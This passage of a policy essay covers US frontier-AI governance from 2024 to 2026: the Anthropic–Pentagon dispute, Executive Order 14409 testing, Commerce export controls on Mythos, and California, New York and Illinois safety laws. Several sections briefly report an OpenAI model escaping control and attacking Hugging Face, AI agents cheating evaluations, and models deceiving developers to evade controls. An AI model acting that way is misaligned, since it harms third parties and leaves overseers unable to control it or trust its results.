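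In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and the body changed its name again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on its NIST web page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the administration used a security power against Anthropic, an AI company that had set limits on military use of its models. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted them available for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon denied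 intending either use, and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports.

On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying AI from Anthropic created a supply-chain risk. The government typically reserves that label for companies from adversary countries. The Pentagon also wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose far more than its own defense contracts.

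The department acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring challenges in separate courts, which reached different results. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious" (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

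On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the other designation but agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the court's judges sounded skeptical of Anthropic at a hearing in May, where the company's lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it.

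In late August a federal judge again ruled against the Pentagon, while the Washington case stayed open. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Undersecretary Emil Michael insisting that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its suppliers.

This dispute concerned what the military may do with a model, not whether the model is safe to release. It still matters for testing because it showed what a company could lose by refusing the government on safety grounds. Anthropic argued that the administration was punishing it for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor.

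The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier's terms of use, should determine how the country fights. That is a good reason to cancel a contract, but a much weaker reason to make other companies avoid the supplier.

### Testing returns

The administration changed its mind about testing because of Mythos. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the new policy "a 180." In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that future models should reach the public only after developers had proven them safe, "just like an FDA drug." The same week, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Goldman reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

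The administration still did not trust the experts who first promoted testing. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI after days in the job. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him.

In an open letter led by Humans First, activists on the right, including Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, asked Trump for an executive order that would make safety tests compulsory before release. They compared the government audits they wanted to those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, also signed, allying the institute with Trump's supporters. Most of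 the dangers the letter listed were security concerns, such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and military operations.

Trump's order did not make testing compulsory. A May draft, which the White House rejected, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version set 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

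Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out this process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
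3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The order set deadlines for agencies but imposed no duty on companies. It expressly ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under these provisions. It provided no new money, and the Commerce Department, home of CAISI, had only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

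Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different authority, export control law, to impose a licensing requirement. In a letter dated June 12, Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that this applied even to the company's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described the measure as "a secret letter issued without warning" and raised the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

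The restriction ended almost as abruptly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed listed organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and that his letter noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Anthropic needed the department's permission to do business when it made that commitment, so the commitment was hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense.

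The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction on Anthropic and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

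The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the final version. The public could not read it, and Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which partners would get early access.

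People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is large because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

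More gaps emerged in September, after the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. The framework had no standard for reporting such incidents to the public, whereas the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Companies still did not know how to submit a model or who would review it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean." The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

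The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as "voluntary in form" and predicted "mandatory implications." Later events support that reading, since any developer that considered declining had seen what the Commerce Department and the Pentagon could do to Anthropic. A government without such leverage may get less cooperation. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

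### What security language gained and lost

The best evidence for the security framing is that the Trump administration kept the testing body, even though it had no interest in the parts of Biden's order on discrimination and workers' rights. In January 2026, the Republican-controlled Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI. In March, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that Congress should give CAISI more money and protect its mission from "political turnover."

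The framing appeals to both parties. A senator who thinks that talk of extinction is a corporate trick may still want to know whether a model can break into a power plant. Testers can also answer that question fairly clearly, because a model either gets into a practice network or fails to. But the framing had been available since 2023, and Trump still revoked Biden's order. The administration returned to testing when Mythos demonstrated the danger, so the demonstration probably influenced that decision more than the framing did.

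The drawback was a narrower idea of safety. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Under the June order, the NSA judges models only by their cyber abilities. A model that deceived its developers but was bad at hacking would fall below the threshold, and so might one that could help to design a pathogen. A cyber benchmark might well have flagged the model that attacked Hugging Face, which was skilled at hacking, but it would not have shown whether the model would stay under its developer's control.

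The narrowing is only partial. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem similar to those that safety advocates study. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum requiring that AI systems for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." This requirement in effect addresses a concern about control, though it covers only the systems that security agencies adopt.

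Executive discretion is the larger problem. The table shows how much of the policy bound companies and who could end each part of it.

| Date | Measure | Binding on companies? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Yes, on all developers above a published threshold | The president, who did so in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | No, companies volunteered | The companies or the government |
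| March 2026 | Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Yes, on Anthropic's military business | The Defense Department or the courts |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | No, companies volunteered | The companies or the government |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | No, it bound only agencies | The president |
| June 12, 2026 | License requirement for Mythos and Fable | Yes, on Anthropic | The Commerce Department, which did so on June 30 |
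| August 2026 | Unpublished testing framework | No, companies volunteered | The companies or the administration |

The 2023 duty applied to every company above a published threshold. The binding measures of 2026 were both aimed at Anthropic, and its competitors had no published standard they could follow to avoid the same treatment. Policy also depended on who had influence at the time. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were clashing over the response to AI, while the architects of Trump's earlier policy had stepped back or were about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

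The administration's discretion worries people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chowdhury feared that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield." The Cato Institute (2026), which favors free markets, objected that nobody outside the process could learn the criteria or the reasons for a decision. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc." In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that the June license requirement raised important questions for the whole industry.

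Officials can reply that they need speed and secrecy. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos within days, while Congress might have needed years. Keeping a benchmark classified also prevents foreign hackers from learning what the NSA looks for and developers from training their models to pass. Both are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't explain why the government should also hide which kinds of models it covers, who reviews them or how a company can contest a decision. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone.

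CAISI's independence came into question in November 2026. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the center formally belongs to the Commerce Department. The America First Policy Institute wanted the center protected from political turnover, but that would take an act of Congress, and bills to put the center into statute had not yet passed.

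## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While federal testing depended on the president, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. All three laws descend from a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, and AI safety advocates campaigned for it alongside actors, unions and student activists.

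### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The operations threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order. The dollar threshold meant that the bill would not cover developers who reached the same scale for less money as computing prices fell. A company that modified someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the changes.

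The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

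A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. **Before training**, the developer had to protect the model from theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe the tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and the public would get a redacted copy.
2. **Before release**, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
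3. **Every year from 2026**, the developer had to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the law. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the thresholds. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own.

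The attorney general could sue over violations. Employees could also seek a court order against a developer that stopped them from reporting dangers to the state or punished them for doing so. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider, among other things, how its safety plan compared with those of its competitors. Violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. A company that spent $1 billion on computing power for a training run therefore risked a $100 million fine for a first violation. The court could also award damages, or order a company to stop before anyone got hurt.

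### The alliance and its opponents

Three organizations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted to prevent catastrophes, and Encode Justice represented young people, who would live longest with the results. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, joined because CalCompute would give the public some of the computing power that large companies controlled.

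The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Service Employees International Union also backed the bill. More than 120 entertainers signed a letter telling Newsom that the bill was about protecting everyone, not just artists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, supported it too. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. Musk called it a "tough call" but said governments should regulate AI as they do other products that could endanger the public.

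Opponents had several distinct objections:

- **Andreessen Horowitz and Meta** argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Meta would have had to take reasonable care over what others did with its models, and startups that build on those models would suffer if it stopped releasing them.
- **OpenAI** said that Congress should set rules for frontier models because they affect national security, and that a state law could drive engineers out of California.
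- **Academics** such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared that the bill would deprive universities of open models and punish developers for other people's misuse.
- **Democrats in Congress** also intervened. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, which was the distraction argument that progressive critics had made in 2023.

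The CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as its global hub.

The worry about open models was the most substantial objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so the bill did not require Meta to recall weights that people had already downloaded. But the duty of care also covered cheaply modified copies, and Meta could not predict how people would modify its models. Supporters could reply that this is a reason for more care before an irreversible release. OpenAI's argument was weaker, because Congress had no comparable bill close to passage.

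People on both sides had financial interests. Li's startup had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had cofounded a company that sold AI safety tools, and he gave up his stake after critics pointed this out. SB 1047's safety duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or more than $10 million on modifying a covered one, and most of the large developers that took a position opposed the bill. It is therefore a poor example of large companies using regulation to shut out small ones.

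### Changes for Anthropic

Wiener weakened the bill several times to reduce opposition. The April 2024 draft would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department and required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In July, Anthropic offered its support if Wiener shifted the bill from enforcing safety rules in advance toward holding companies responsible after a disaster.

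In August Wiener removed the division and the perjury provision. He replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," which is closer to ordinary negligence law. He also limited the fines for unsafe practices to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million threshold for companies that modify existing models as a concession to open-source developers. He kept the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

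Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," although it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28 and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had approved an earlier version 32–1 in May, so opposition there had grown even as the bill became milder.

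### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, "taking the side of most though not all of Silicon Valley," according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). In his letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted a framework grounded in evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving.

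Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

The first objection is a reason to cover more models, yet a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it does not explain much about the veto. The second makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, because its risk depends on where an employer uses it. It applies less well to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that person could be using an ordinary chatbot. Newsom's request for evidence had more practical effect, because he appointed a group of experts to supply it.

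The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047*. Economic Security California Action also accused Newsom of ignoring voters in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The bill's level of support is hard to know because poll results depended heavily on the wording of the questions. In polls that supporters commissioned, more than three-quarters of voters favored the bill. In a poll for the chamber of commerce, 28% favored it after hearing that startups might have to pay tens of millions in fines.

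### California tries again: SB 53

Newsom chose Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as one of three leaders of the expert group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state would let companies design their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models. It would also require them to disclose those practices and would find ways to check the disclosures.

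When Senator Scott Wiener introduced his new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, it covered CalCompute and whistleblower protections. On July 9 he added disclosure duties for the largest developers, and in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* he presented them as the recommendations of the governor's own group. That made a second veto harder to justify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in July that the new state bills left out SB 1047's most disputed parts, such as liability, and focused on transparency.

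SB 53 became weaker before it passed. One draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The committee drew that idea from the experts' report too, but the final law does not require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments had narrowed which workers could claim protection. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, while SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage that risk. An engineer who notices a danger outside their own duties may therefore have no protection.

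Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Newsom signed it on the 29th, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the law stronger than a simple disclosure rule. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

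### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending by the industry's super PACs. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul kept SB 1047's strongest rule, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

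Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act close to California's law. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it. The amendment removed the release ban and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

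MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had also included audits and whistleblower protections. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so officials can adjust the details without returning to the legislature.

Illinois then restored the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the law's main advance over the other two. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier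 AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the requirements to adopt a framework and undergo audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the three laws as they now stand.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, and costly modifications of them | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to California's, with an exemption for academic research | Large frontier developers, on California's model |
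| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for staff who manage catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
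| Maximum fine | 10% of training costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dropped along the way | Frontier Model Division, perjury, most fines before harm | Audits, broader whistleblower protection | Release ban, audits, whistleblower protection, higher fines | SB 1047's release ban and shutdown duty |

If a company's tests showed that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. SB 53 instead requires the company to follow its own published framework. If the company committed in its framework to withholding such a model, releasing it would break the law. If the framework allows release with certain safeguards, the act gives the state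 no power to judge those safeguards inadequate.

The fines are smaller too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and it is trivial for the leading companies. The companies probably have more to fear from a public finding that they broke their own safety promises.

In October 2026, John Bailey described the three enacted laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. That description fits the statutes, except that Illinois also requires audits. Bailey called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His institute generally favors free markets, so his support suggests that the approach had won some acceptance beyond the coalition behind SB 1047.

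### Why the narrower laws passed

The laws that followed SB 1047 might have passed because more people supported them, because companies had come to accept transparency, or because the bills' sponsors asked for less. The votes provide little evidence that support had grown.

| Bill | Lower house | Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 48–16 | 30–9 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 59 in favor | 29–8 | Signed |
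| RAISE Act, original text | 119–22 | 58–1 | Signed after a deal to rewrite it |
| Illinois SB 315 | 110–0 | 52–5 | Signed |

SB 53's final Senate vote comes from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), its Assembly vote from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Illinois votes from Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Senate had earlier approved SB 53 by 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but that was before Wiener added the disclosure duties. The fair comparison with SB 1047's 30–9 vote is therefore SB 53's final Senate vote of 29–8, which is almost the same.

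SB 53 won more support in the Assembly than SB 1047, which received 48 of 80 votes, six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. SB 53 cleared that mark, but this mattered little in practice because California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. SB 1047 had enough votes to pass but lacked the governor's support, and New York's bill ran into the same obstacle after passing by even larger margins.

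The second explanation is partly right. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 turned much of that promise into law, which required little extra of them and bound rivals who might otherwise break it. But the companies had already made the promise when they fought SB 1047, which also required published plans. Their willingness to publish plans was not enough to make them accept that bill's liability and release ban.

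The third explanation fits the evidence from both states best. In New York, the same legislature and sponsors produced two versions of the bill within a year, and the governor accepted only the one without the release ban and the large fines. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the removal of New York's audit requirement to negotiations with "heavy industry influence." Narrower demands gave the companies less to oppose and let governors sign a law without breaking with the industry.

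Illinois complicates this account because its sponsors asked for more than California's had, yet their bill passed the House with no votes against it. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had split from the rest of the technology lobby, which still opposed the bill. The two companies also had a reason to want another similar law. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard out of matching state laws. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the country's AI market (Dougherty 2026). Once companies had written frameworks for California, requiring an audit of them was a fairly small addition that would have met more resistance in a first law.

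This pattern of adding to earlier laws may be deliberate. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set." In Michigan, a Republican, Representative Sarah Lightner, also introduced a similar bill in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a security think tank in Washington, points to signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

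Investors did not join that consensus. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, and that bills like California's and New York's impose costs on other states far greater than their local benefits. Courts can strike down a state law for that reason, but the test is hard to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Publishing a plan and reporting accidents probably costs less than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork rule, so the argument would have had more force against SB 1047's release ban.

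### What the compromise left out

An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in the narrower approach. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An escape followed by a break-in at another company would very likely have qualified, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning of it. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly argue that an attack that hurt nobody fell outside both definitions.

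Supporters of SB 53 never presented it as a complete answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to collect evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. According to the report, California will still need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, provided the state learns about incidents that would justify a different approach.

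California has since begun to prepare for more outside checks on AI developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. One provides for state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other sets independence standards for AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. On September 18, 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to make recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 included versions of all of these except embedded auditors.

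## The defeat of a ban on state AI laws in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing AI laws for ten years. California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted laws on frontier AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill after an alliance of left-wing Democrats, Republican governors, unions, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon turned against it. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

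### From the House to the Senate

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, which contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models or automated decisions, with exceptions mainly for laws that made AI easier to deploy or treated it like any other technology. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

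The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, and Woolf reports that opposition to the moratorium picked up only afterward. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. The House would have to vote again on the Senate's version, and Greene warned that she would vote no if the moratorium was still there, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously because the bill had passed by only one vote.

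The moratorium's supporters wanted it in a budget bill because the bill could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. But Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Cruz's committee tied the ban to federal funding. Its June 5 text made the ten-year pause a condition of $500 million in new broadband grants, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the grants. The change also made it harder to win support for the ban. Axios (2025) found that some Republicans valued the AI laws their states already had, and that some disliked the risk to popular internet grants.

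Much of the resistance came from officials in Trump's party. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once his press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but rejected a clause that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens." Inside Privacy also counts 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all fifty states among the opponents. An official at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Josh Hawley was one of the first senators to call for killing the proposal outright.

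### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children and those protecting people's voices and likenesses, a concern for Tennessee's musicians. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an undue burden on AI, and a company could have argued in court that almost any costly rule was such a burden.

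The deal lasted about a day. According to Woolf, Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Bannon told the *Wall Street Journal* that "tech bros" could not go without regulation for a decade. On June 30 Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

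It is hard to know how much Bannon's pressure mattered. Blackburn said publicly that the new language did not satisfy the people who most needed protection, and she had reason to worry about that even without him. It is also unclear whether the deal would have survived with her support, because press accounts differed. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum, while Axios described difficulty finding enough votes for the provision.

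### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. He had withdrawn the compromise and blamed its failure on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups," among others. Newser notes that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed it.

Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to strike the clause. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, and Collins and Blackburn were sponsoring the amendment, which made at least 52 votes. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that at about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." After that, voting for the moratorium would have offended governors and parents in a senator's home state without saving it.

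At least 52 senators, and perhaps many more, therefore genuinely opposed the moratorium, but the other votes are little evidence of what those senators wanted. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had less to lose because he had just announced his retirement. He said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

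### Different reasons for the same vote

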